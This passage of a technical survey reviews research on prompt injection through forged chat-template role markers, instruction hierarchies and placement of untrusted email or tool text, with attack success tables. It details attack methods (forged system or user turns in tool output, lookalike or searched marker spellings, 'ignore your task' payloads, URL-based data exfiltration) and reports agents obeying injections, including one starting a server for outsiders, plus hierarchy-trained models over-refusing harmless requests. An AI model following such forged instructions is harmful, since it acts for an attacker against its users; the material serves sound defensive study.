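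To handle the template, the program first renders the conversation with a placeholder for each message. Any marker in this string must come from the template, since the messages are not in it yet. The program cuts the string at the markers and writes their identifiers directly. It then replaces the placeholders with the messages and runs the text between markers through the content encoder. It encodes each stretch whole, with template wording and message content together, so that ordinary text splits into the same tokens as before.

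Let $B$ be the set of identifiers that the subword model can produce on its own. When the table is empty, every identifier in the encoded message is in $B$. So if $B\cap C=\varnothing$, the safety condition holds for every text, including attack strings with new spellings.

The proviso about $B$ matters for Kimi-K2, which has five tool markers in its base vocabulary. The subword model can assemble these markers from ordinary characters, so emptying the table is not enough. For such cases, Zhan, Song and colleagues built an encoder that considers every way of dividing the text into vocabulary entries, discards those that use a reserved identifier, and takes the shortest that remains. At least one always remains because the vocabulary has an entry for each byte.

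They also describe a shortcut that fails, which is to call the subword model directly. This avoids the table but also skips the steps that prepare text for the model. That version drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. It looks correct when the developer tests it on role markers, which contain neither leading spaces nor emoji.

Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes an earlier form of the same idea. The company's first tokenizer wrapped a user's message in instruction tags and encoded them along with the text, at about three tokens per tag. Anyone could type another tag in the middle of a message. Later versions encode only the message and place two reserved identifiers around it, and no string in Mistral's own library corresponds to them. The same model can lose this protection if a server builds the whole prompt as a string before tokenizing it. In experiments by Yang and colleagues,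 typed markers reached Mistral's Ministral-3-8B as reserved tokens under standard tokenization.

### What each defence does to ordinary text

Developers who do not change the tokenizer can sanitise the message instead. Yang and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Stripping deletes the marker strings, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for full-width lookalikes. To test the guarantees, they generated 16,415 altered versions of marker strings. Without a defence, 27.3% produced a reserved token, and with `split_special_tokens` 5.1% did. None did with nameless tokenization or with filters that list the marker strings.

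Nameless tokenization caused no measurable loss of accuracy on harmless material. The test had 296 items, each asking a model to classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether one sentence follows from another, or answer a question from a passage. Every prompt had the same tokens as under standard tokenization. Average accuracy over five models was 88.9%, against 89.1% without a defence, and the difference came from one model whose outputs vary between identical runs. Zhan, Song and colleagues likewise found that their encoder changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo.

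The methods perform differently when a message legitimately contains markers, for example when a colleague emails a log file from a chat system. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 test items around short transcripts that included the model's own markers. The model had to copy the transcript, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each marker with the word "redacted". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

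| Defence | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Strip | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Mask | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escape | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Standard tokenization does badly because a model copying a marker generates the reserved token, which ends its turn. Sanitising removes the text that the question is about. Masking and escaping did slightly better than nameless tokenization at redaction, where the exact characters matter least. Because the transcripts were synthetic, the scores measure how much a sanitiser damages text that contains markers, but not how often such text appears in a real inbox.

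### How much the reserved token adds to an attack

In the attack tests, Yang and colleagues added the same injected instruction to each of the 296 items and varied only what came before it. The instruction told the model to ignore its task and print a chosen string. In the plain version, nothing came before it. In the lookalike version, misspelled markers did. The forged versions used real markers to open a new user message, system message or tool result. The system prompt stated the task and said nothing about injections. Average attack success rates, in per cent, were:

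| Attack | None | Strip | Mask | Escape | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Lookalike markers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Forged user message | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system message | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

Removing the reserved tokens lowers the success rate of a forged user message only from 99.9% to 92.8%. Even without those tokens, text that looks like a boundary raises the rate by 30.4 percentage points over a plain instruction, and the tokens add another 7.1. Stripping and masking lower the rate to 74.6% and 77.8% respectively, but only when the attacker spells the markers correctly. Misspelled markers succeed 93.0% of the time whichever defence is in place.

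The average gain of 7.1 points comes almost entirely from Ministral-3-8B, where the reserved tokens added 32.8 points. On the other four models they added two points or less. GPT-OSS-20B already obeyed the plain instruction 98.0% of the time, so no marker could add more than two points there. With a second injected instruction, worded as a request for a verification code, the reserved tokens added nothing on average.

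The set-up also limited the effect, because the untrusted text was already in a user message and forging another user message gave it no higher role. An attacker has more to gain when the text sits in a tool message, as the stranger's email does. When Zhan, Song and colleagues forged markers in tool output, the reserved tokens made a far larger difference on three of four model families.

Under nameless tokenization, the average success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. Real reserved tokens let the attack put its instruction in a separate system message and then open a new user message for the model to answer. Yang and colleagues note that without those tokens, the instruction and its useless markers stay inside the message the model is answering. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 100.0% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. That drop is much smaller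 than in the paper's opening illustration, where the rate for the same Qwen model fell from 100.0% to 4.2% over 24 documents. The average increase does not help an attacker who can choose any method, because lookalike markers work even better.

The rate at which models obeyed forged tool results fell the most, from 33.1% to 7.4%, but only two of the five templates have a tool role. Ministral almost never obeyed this attack under standard or nameless tokenization, so the whole fall comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 66.2% to 14.5%. Masking, however, raised Ministral's rate from 0.0% to 76.7%.

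### When the system prompt also defends

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with one more sentence in the system prompt, which told the model that the user message was data and that it should ignore any instruction there. The results, again in per cent, depend heavily on the model:

| Model | Plain instruction | Lookalike markers | Forged user message, standard | Forged user message, nameless |
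|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 54.1 | 98.3 | 50.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.0 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

On Llama and Ministral, the added sentence stops almost every plain instruction but hardly any forged user messages. The reserved tokens now matter because the easier attack no longer works. With them removed, a forged message succeeds about as often as a lookalike, as expected, since both then reach the model as ordinary text shaped like a boundary. On Llama, that is still 50.0% of the time. On Qwen and GPT-OSS, a plain instruction succeeds most of the time anyway, so closing the token route does little to stop an attacker, although Qwen's rate for forged tool results did fall from 53.4% to 0.7%.

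Training can make the tokenizer matter less, but some combinations of training and tokenization remain unsafe. Yang and colleagues tested three versions of one model. On the version with no special training, nameless tokenization lowered the success rate of forged system messages from 98.0% to 66.6%. On a version that adds a learned role vector to each token, it lowered the success rate of forged user messages from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system messages from 20.6% to 63.2%. The third version, ASIDE, represents instructions and data differently from the first layer on. It kept the success rate of every attack at or below 0.3% with either tokenization, but its accuracy on harmless items was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for the version with no special training.

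An attacker who knows that typed markers will arrive as ordinary text can also search for spellings that succeed more often. Zhan, Song and colleagues did this against their own encoder, trying more than a hundred spellings per model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of six respellings fixed in advance succeeded in 52.8% of cases, and the best spelling from the search succeeded in 92.2%. The best attack without the defence succeeded in 98.0%. On three of four models, the most successful spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose learned vector lies close to the marker's. The safety condition held throughout, because none of these spellings contains a reserved identifier.

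### Hosted services

Developers who run an open-weight model can inspect its tokenizer, but customers of a hosted service cannot see the token identifiers their text is converted into. OpenAI warns in the comments of tiktoken, its published tokenizer library, that special tokens can be used to trick a model. In GeneNetwork's copy of the code, the library by default raises an error when the input contains the text of a special token, and an option encodes that text as ordinary tokens instead. A service that kept the default would block a forged marker by rejecting the request, but a stranger could then stop the email assistant from summarising the inbox by sending it an email containing a single marker.

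It is unclear whether OpenAI's service does this. A developer's post on its forum, *Model fails to generate after generating special tokens*, quotes an error message attributing the failure to "special tokens in the input". The error appeared only when the developer allowed a longer reply, so tokens the model generated may have caused it.

There is firmer evidence that other systems have treated typed special tokens as real ones. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues reported that text spelling out image or video placeholders could crash software that serves models. They listed Microsoft Azure, Google Vertex AI and Nvidia's NIM among the affected platforms, and said that all three companies had fixed the fault after reports in July and August 2025. They also tried to reach other users' conversations this way and failed. According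 to their slides, almost no open models use Hugging Face's own protection, and serving software would not start with it on, but they gave no count. OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) confirms the crash in versions of vLLM, a widely used serving engine, before 0.20.0.

These crashes involved media placeholders, so they do not prove that the cloud platforms also accepted typed role markers. Zhan, Song and colleagues checked typed markers directly in vLLM 0.11.0 and found that six chat and tool markers reached the model as reserved tokens when typed in a user message or a tool result.

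A provider that encodes typed role markers as ordinary text meets the safety condition, but its model may still follow them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed models still often obeyed text in tool output that looked like role markers. The paper also describes encoding typed markers as ordinary text as normal for modern templates, but the audits contradict this for the defaults of open-weight models.

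## Experiments on which role carries untrusted text

If the composition code and the tokenizer work as intended, the stranger's entire email reaches the model inside the message the developer chose for it, which could be a system, user, assistant or tool message. These labels have an effect only because of training, so measuring how much the choice matters requires experiments.

### Training a model to rank its sources

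In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking messages by privilege, with system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits them with the first training-based response to prompt injection, and adds that no published method has since trained a ranking of more than three or four levels.

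Under this ranking, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned, which Wallace and colleagues define as sharing the goals and limits of the higher-ranked instructions. For example, a car-sales bot should answer in Spanish if a user asks it to. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them, as when the user tells the bot to become a gardening helper. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can continue without it, and refuse otherwise.

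To create training data for aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the ranking and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if the whole request were in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to respond as if the lower-ranked text were absent.

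For closed tasks, such as translating or summarising a text, the researchers used only misaligned examples, because nothing in the text should count as an instruction. To obtain correct answers, they ran a model with an extra system message warning it to treat instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard the cases where the injection still succeeded, then trained on the remaining answers without the warning. In one example, the task is to find the main verbs in a text, and the text is an order to become a greeting bot and output a phrase, so the correct answer is "are, output".

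For web pages, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that wrote injections into search results, and taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as though the injections were absent. They treated every instruction in these results as misaligned, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Their own definition allows a web page to contain an aligned instruction, such as where to click for a match score.

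The trained model was more robust on every main test than a comparison model that had the same fine-tuning without the hierarchy examples, by up to 63% for attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including injections through tools other than browsing. Explaining the hierarchy in a system prompt worked much less well than training, although combining the two sometimes helped further. In borderline cases, however, the trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that resembled attacks.

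The held-out attacks included jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's safety training. According to the paper's appendix, these were placed in the system message. The ranking gives that message the highest priority, so it can't explain the improvement on jailbreaks. The cause may be a general tendency to resist text that looks like an attack. Wallace and colleagues expected strong adversarial attacks to keep working. Their tests used fixed collections of attacks and held-out examples, with no attacker adapting to the trained model.

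### How the vendors' interfaces rank roles

OpenAI built the ranking into its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the order in the first version as platform, developer, user, tool. It also quotes a rule that, by default, treats quoted text, JSON, XML, YAML, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data in any message. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the second version ends the order with "untrusted text" instead of "tool". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Rank does not guarantee obedience, because under the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) the model obeys users and developers except in specific categories where it must refuse or give a safe partial answer.

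He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, mapped four current interfaces onto three levels:

| Interface | System level | User level | Tool level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat Completions | system and developer messages | user messages | tool messages |
| OpenAI Responses | system and developer messages | user messages | function-call output items |
| Anthropic Messages | system instructions | ordinary content in user messages | tool-result blocks inside user messages |
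| Google Gemini Interactions | system instruction | user input | function-result items |

Anthropic's API carries tool results inside user messages, and only the block type marks them as tool results. A developer who pastes a stranger's email into a text block of such a message raises it from tool text to user text without changing any role name.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to put third-party content only in tool-result blocks, never in the system prompt or plain user text, because the company has trained its Claude models to treat instructions in tool results with scepticism. A developer's own instruction may therefore have no effect in a tool result, or Claude may flag it as an injection, so such instructions belong in a user message after the result.

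Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how an application can add system messages partway through a conversation, and says that Claude ranks system text above user text when the two conflict. It warns that a retrieved document placed in such a message would gain the authority of the application's operator. Yet it recommends the same channel for a follow-up that the user types while Claude is still running tools, introduced as something the user sent. This lets Claude take in the new request without dropping its current work, but it also puts the user's text in the system role, which breaks the condition that no source should receive a role above its authority. The breach matters little when the user is the person to be protected, but more when the application has rules that its users want to escape. Claude does not apply the ranking strictly, since Anthropic has trained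 it to resist even system instructions that appear to work against the user.

Vendor documents describe what the companies intend and have trained their models to do. They don't report attack success rates, so a developer cannot learn from them how much safer it is to put an email in one role than in another.

### One payload in three roles

Helia Estévez measured such a difference at the security company NCC Group. Estévez (2025), in *Where You Inject Matters*, had GPT-4o mini answer a user's question from a supplied context, and hid an injection in the context. It asked the model to summarise the conversation, encode the summary and print it as part of a web address, which is a common way to smuggle data out. An attempt succeeded if the printed address contained information from the conversation. Estévez ran it 100 times with the context in each of three roles:

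| Role of the context | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| System | 86% |
| Assistant | 92% |
| User | 52% |

With 100 runs per role, chance could move each figure by about 10 percentage points at most. The gap of at least 34 points between the user role and the other two is therefore real for this prompt, while the 6 points between system and assistant could be noise. But the runs all repeat one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's word choices partly random, so they only measure how consistently GPT-4o mini reacted to one payload under one short system prompt. The gap could be different with another payload, a stricter system prompt or a newer model.

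Estévez attributes the result to hierarchy training, which makes sense for the system role but fits the assistant role poorly. Wallace and colleagues rank a model's own outputs below user messages, so a model that followed their ranking would have resisted the assistant version more than the user version. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, perhaps because it tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, forged assistant messages had a similar advantage over user messages.

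Estévez tested three roles, none of them a tool role, and concludes that developers should confine untrusted data to the user role. This seems to contradict Anthropic's advice, but the test doesn't show whether a tool role would be better. Wallace and colleagues give similar advice in a footnote about summarising bots, where the document also arrives without a tool call. They put the task in the system message and the third party's text in the user message. Estévez proposes that model developers add a separate role for data, which could hold such documents.

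### When instructions conflict openly

A larger group of tests has no attacker and gives a model two incompatible instructions in different roles. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues built IHEval, a benchmark covering system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reprints some of its items. In one, the system message forbids commas, and the user asks for a travel itinerary with at least three commas. Simple code can check which instruction the model followed. The benchmark also includes a prompt that gives the model an explicit ranking of these sources, with conversation history between the user's current message and tool outputs.

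*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes the same order as

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}$$

and gives an example showing why tool text is harder to judge than commas. The system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool returns an email. In one conversation the email is plain information. In another, the identical email implies a request to share the details. Whether a message contains an instruction depends on the messages around it, so no label attached on arrival can settle the matter.

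Not all current models follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in others the role made no difference. Within the Gemma-4 family, the advantage of the system message grew with model size. Llama-3.1-8B usually sided with the user, and in a follow-up experiment on four of the conflicts it obeyed the system message only about 13% of the time. A developer who runs such a model gains little from putting rules in the system message, even if the code keeps untrusted text out of it. The conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, and the paper leaves open whether the results carry over to conflicts about safety.

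According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), the tool-use items in IHEval supply the tool calls and outputs in advance, so the model never chooses a tool or changes anything in an environment. A model that correctly ignores a stray instruction in one prepared output might still go wrong many steps into a real task.

Scoring by language models can also mislead. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) asked language models to judge which of two answers followed the instructions better. On items drawn mostly from simple conflicts of the IHEval kind, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing, because they tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user and broke the system message. Scoring by code, such as counting commas, does not have this bias. Training a model on the judges' preferences would reward it for obeying the user over the system message.

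Developers of training data have continued the approach of Wallace and colleagues. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for teaching the hierarchy to frontier models. In one of its attacks, a message claims a higher numerical priority than the real system message to extract a secret PIN. The model has to learn to disregard the claim because it is only text in a lower-ranked message. The Gravity-Weighted paper uses five levels in training, so that the penalty for a violation can depend on how far up the ranking it reaches.

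The most direct evidence about roles in a 2026 model is a single case. He et al. had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, read an instruction to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. When the instruction arrived as tool text, the agent inspected the server, recognised the danger and declined. When the agent instead passed the job to a second agent, the software presented the request as a user message, and the second agent started the server. Role was not the only difference, because the second agent also began a new conversation and ran the script directly instead of inspecting it first. He et al. found the same weakness in six coding agents, so whatever the exact cause, text should keep its original role when software copies it into a new prompt.

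### Marking text inside a message

Sometimes one message has to hold text from several sources, such as when the user pastes in a stranger's paragraph or a tool returns ten emails. The developer can then mark the untrusted part.

Delimiters are the simplest marks. The code writes one fixed string before the untrusted text and another after it. An attacker who knows the closing string can forge it, just like a typed heading, so the code can instead generate a new random separator for each request. Suppose it contains $b$ random bits. An email of $n$ characters has at most $n$ substrings of the separator's length, and if the attacker wrote the email without knowing the separator, then

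$$\Pr[\text{the email contains the separator}]\le \frac{n}{2^{b}}.$$

For an email of a million characters and a separator with 128 random bits, this probability is less than 1 in $10^{32}$. The separator must be fresh and must not leak, for instance through a summary that quotes it.

That bound applies only to exact copies of the separator. An approximate copy may still fool the model, as misspelled role markers did in tests by Yang and colleagues.

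Anthropic recommends placing each third-party string in a JSON object, with its source and sender in other fields, and describes the result as unambiguous. It is unambiguous to a JSON parser, because any quotation mark inside the string is escaped with a backslash and cannot end it. A language model was trained on a great deal of JSON but has no parser, so escaping does not guarantee that it will recognise where the string ends. Standard JSON encoding also leaves angle brackets unchanged and therefore gives no protection against a ChatML marker typed into the string.

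Spotlighting marks all of the untrusted text, not just its edges. In one form, datamarking, the code inserts a chosen character throughout the text, for example between words, and the system prompt explains that marked words are data. In another, the code encodes the text, for example in Base64, and the model must decode it. An attacker who fakes the end of the untrusted text gains little, because the words after it are marked or encoded too. Encoded text is harder for the model to read, and a weak model may misread an email it is supposed to summarise.

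Reminders are repeated warnings not to follow instructions in the untrusted text, and they leave that text unmarked. Their position matters because a warning at the start of a long session may come thousands of words before the email it concerns.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of separating text in a simulation with GPT-5.6-luna. The 887 test cases included legitimate requests, requests outside the agent's purpose, deliberate misuse and attacks. Without protection, the model behaved correctly in 69% of cases, averaged over the four classes. Randomised separators raised this to 81%. A structured prompt format, borrowed from a method that normally also trains the model, raised it to 80% overall and from 44% to 64% on attacks alone.

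These figures probably measure refusal more than the safe reading of untrusted mail. For every class except the legitimate requests, Copty and colleagues counted only a full refusal as success. Under the rule as they describe it, an agent that ignored an instruction in a tool response and finished the user's task might count as a failure, although an email assistant should behave that way. Of the 185 attacks, 81 arrived indirectly. The simulation also produced plans and answers without executing any actions.

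### The INFUSE benchmark

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested marking and reminders on agents that each ran in a sealed container and issued one shell command per turn. The 40 tasks included fixing bugs, configuring software and writing documentation. The researchers wrote 56 attacks and planted them in file names, file contents, settings files, terminal output and archives that the agent would come across. A language model judged whether the injection had changed what the agent did, and separate code looked for concrete traces such as an altered credential.

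Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without a defence, the judge rated 19.6% of attacks successful on average. Newer models were not reliably safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4, and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the highest of all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the low rate as evidence of robustness.

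GPT-5's failures expose a gap in ranking instructions. The model often treated an injected instruction as a step the user's task required, carried it out, and completed the user's task as well. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Ranking helps only when instructions conflict, and an attacker can avoid an open conflict by presenting the injected instruction as a prerequisite. In the email assistant, the stranger might claim that the inbox summary cannot proceed until the payroll mail has been sent to an outside address. A model that accepts this claim will treat the instruction as aligned under Wallace and colleagues' definitions. Treating every instruction in tool text as misaligned, as they did in training, closes the gap, but the model then ignores some useful instructions too.

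To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues took 20 of the attacks, up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and five models. That selection explains the high starting rate. The averages were:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Task in brackets, with a reminder after every tool output | 14.3% |
| Typed delimiters around every tool output | about 26% |
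| Paraphrasing tool outputs to remove commands | about 42% |
| Separate safety classifier, Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Separate safety classifier, Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The bracketed task included an instruction to follow nothing else, and the reminder repeated that instruction each time the agent read something. Typed delimiters marked the kind of source, such as file content. Both lowered average attack success considerably, while paraphrasing raised it slightly on two models.

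Nguyen and colleagues call the delimiters purely structural, but each wrapped output also ended with a sentence telling the agent not to follow instructions from untrusted data. No version had delimiters without that sentence, so the test cannot show how much of the effect came from the delimiters themselves. Much of it may well have come from the sentence, since the stronger defence relied mainly on words.

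The effects on usefulness varied by model. The reminders raised the task completion rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 42.4 points, presumably because injected instructions no longer diverted it from the task, but lowered that of Gemma-3-12B by 16.9. Delimiters lowered Gemma's rate by 18.3 points and GPT-4o mini's by 3.6. For an email assistant, a rule to follow only the original request has a drawback that these tasks hardly test. A user may ask the assistant to do what a colleague's email says, and it should then follow some of the text in that email.

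The remaining 14.3% is an average against fixed attacks written by hand without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker could copy the delimiters, which were fixed strings, or claim to be the author of the reminders. For four of the five models, the runs with reminders or delimiters covered only seven of the ten tasks, so some comparisons use different sets of cases. The judge also tended to miss successful attacks, overlooking 24 of the 60 that human readers had identified in a sample weighted towards disputed cases. Another test repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% worked again. The ordering of the defences is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

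### Where each source belongs in the email assistant

These results support some placements better than others:

| Source | Placement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's rules | system message, or developer message where the interface has one | hierarchy training and vendor convention; tests show that some open models favour the user |
| User's question | user message | convention |
| Emails from colleagues and strangers | tool result, never a system or assistant message | Estévez's test against system and assistant; vendor guidance for tool over user |
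| Sender and source of each email | separate JSON fields in the tool result | convention |
| Passage that the user pastes in | user message, inside a fresh random separator if the interface can detect a paste | proof against exact copies; simulated evidence of benefit |
| Reminder that mail is data | after the tool result, in a user or system message | INFUSE for the reminder; Anthropic's guidance for its place |
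| User's settings | system message, in sentences the developer wrote | reasoning from the composition properties |
| Expenses skill | user message, unless the developer has reviewed the text | judgement |

The choice between a tool result and a user message matters most for the stranger's email, but there is little public evidence about it beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their training and the one GPT-5.5 case, in which more than the role changed. A developer can test the choice with little effort by running the same emails in each role on the model the application will use, trying several payloads and counting how often the assistant still completes the user's request.

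Settings can be preset choices instead of free text. If the rule about outside mail is a checkbox, the settings file stores only a yes or a no, and fixed code writes the matching sentence into the system message. Corrupting the file could then switch the rule off but not add a new one.

Every role has a drawback for the skill. If the skill is placed in a tool result, a well-trained model would treat its steps as data and might not follow them. If it is placed in the system message, a stranger's text would have the developer's authority. Placing it in a user message keeps it usable and leaves the developer's rules above it, at least on models that rank system text over user text. However, this gives the skill's author the same standing as the user, and the message doesn't identify which of them wrote each instruction.

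## Experiments with forged role markers in tool output

Suppose an attacker disguises a request to forward payroll mail by adding text that imitates the end of the tool message and the start of a user or system message. If the model treats the forged boundary as real, it gives the request the priority of a trusted instruction, so the instruction hierarchy works in the attacker's favour.

### ChatInject

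Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much the disguise adds. They tested six models with public templates and three closed ones on InjecAgent and on three of AgentDojo's environments: Slack, travel and banking. The attacker's text was either a single instruction, after a line telling the model to ignore everything earlier, or a seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant talk themselves into the attacker's task. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and the researchers checked them by hand. Each version came as plain text or inside forged messages in the target model's own template. The average attack success rates over the six open models, in per cent, were:

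| Attacker's text | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, plain text | 5.18 | 15.13 |
| Instruction, forged messages | 32.05 | 45.90 |
| Conversation, plain text | 19.97 | 7.72 |
| Conversation, forged messages | 38.97 | 52.33 |

Putting a single instruction in forged messages raised the rate at which models followed it about sixfold on AgentDojo and threefold on InjecAgent. The forged versions did not always beat both plain ones, although Chang and colleagues write that they did on every model. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B followed the plain conversation in 60.9% of cases and the single instruction in forged messages in 54.8%. A persuasive story with typed role names can therefore be as effective as forged role markers.

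The effect of forged role markers varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain instruction but followed the forged version in 57.3% of cases, while Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template has weak role markers, which leaves an attacker little to imitate. That may be part of the reason, although Grok-2's rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.1% to 19.3%. The forged markers also tended to keep models from completing the user's task. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain instruction and 35.0% under the forged one.

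The closed models' templates are secret, so Chang and colleagues attacked these models with templates from open models. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted most templates on AgentDojo, but on InjecAgent Qwen's template raised the success rate against it from 1.4% to 27.4%. The researchers infer that closed models use templates similar to those of their open relatives. However, a related model's template isn't always the most effective. On InjecAgent, the template from Google's Gemma-3 worked best against Grok-3. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use can also combine several templates in one email, which was more effective than the plain instruction on all three models tested.

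Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, searched for better templates automatically. To score a candidate with little computation, they told the model to number its replies and planted a forged reply numbered 2. If the model numbered its next reply 3, it had treated the forged reply as its own. Their best templates succeeded in 79.76% of AgentDojo attacks on average across seven closed models. In the same comparison, ChatInject reached 38.46%, no better than the 39.86% for the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks, which puts the instruction between information tags. The size of ChatInject's advantage therefore depends heavily on which plain attack it is compared with.

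### Defences that work on the text

Chang and colleagues tested three prompt-based defences on Qwen3-235B and Grok-3: adding a warning to the instructions, putting delimiters around tool output, and repeating the user's request after it. With any of these in place, forged messages still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks did with no defence. The defences were therefore not enough, but this comparison does not measure how much each one reduced the success of forged messages.

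Two detectors lowered the success rate, but when either flagged a tool result, the application deleted all of it, and the agent often returned nothing to the user. In the email assistant, one malicious email would hide a whole morning's mail. Deleting known markers by exact match is also easy to evade. When Chang and colleagues changed a random 10% of the template's characters, the forged messages still succeeded more often than the plain-text ones.

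When the researchers wrote the template in lookalike Unicode characters, the success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen3-235B and from 51.4% to 0.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Both lower rates match those for the plain instruction. The substitution stops the tokenizer from producing reserved tokens but also changes the spelling, so the markers' effect could depend on the tokens or on the spelling.

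### The same characters as different tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues separated the two by running open-weight models themselves and supplying the token IDs directly. They built pairs of prompts with identical characters, encoding the forged markers as reserved tokens in one prompt and as ordinary subword tokens in the other.

The forged text closed the tool message, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction, and reopened a user message. The experiment used 400 InjecAgent cases for direct harm and 400 for data theft. An attack counted as a success when the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

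Splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might change the model's behaviour by itself. In a control, which they call "matched", the markers therefore stay reserved while ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in unusual fragments, enough to make the token counts equal. The identity gap is the difference that remains:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{ASR}(\text{matched})-\mathrm{ASR}(\text{split}),$$

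where ASR is the attack success rate. For direct harm on GLM-4.5, the gap is $71.1-11.1=60.0$ percentage points. The full results, in per cent and with the gap in points, were:

| Model | Goal | Reserved | Matched | Split | No markers | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | harm | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | harm | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
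| Llama-3.1-8B | theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harm | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | harm | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

On three of the four model families, encoding the markers as ordinary text lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. The extra tokens had little effect, since the matched control stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack throughout. On Llama and Seed-OSS, markers encoded this way succeeded less often than role names typed as words, so an attacker who can't get reserved tokens would do better not to imitate those templates.

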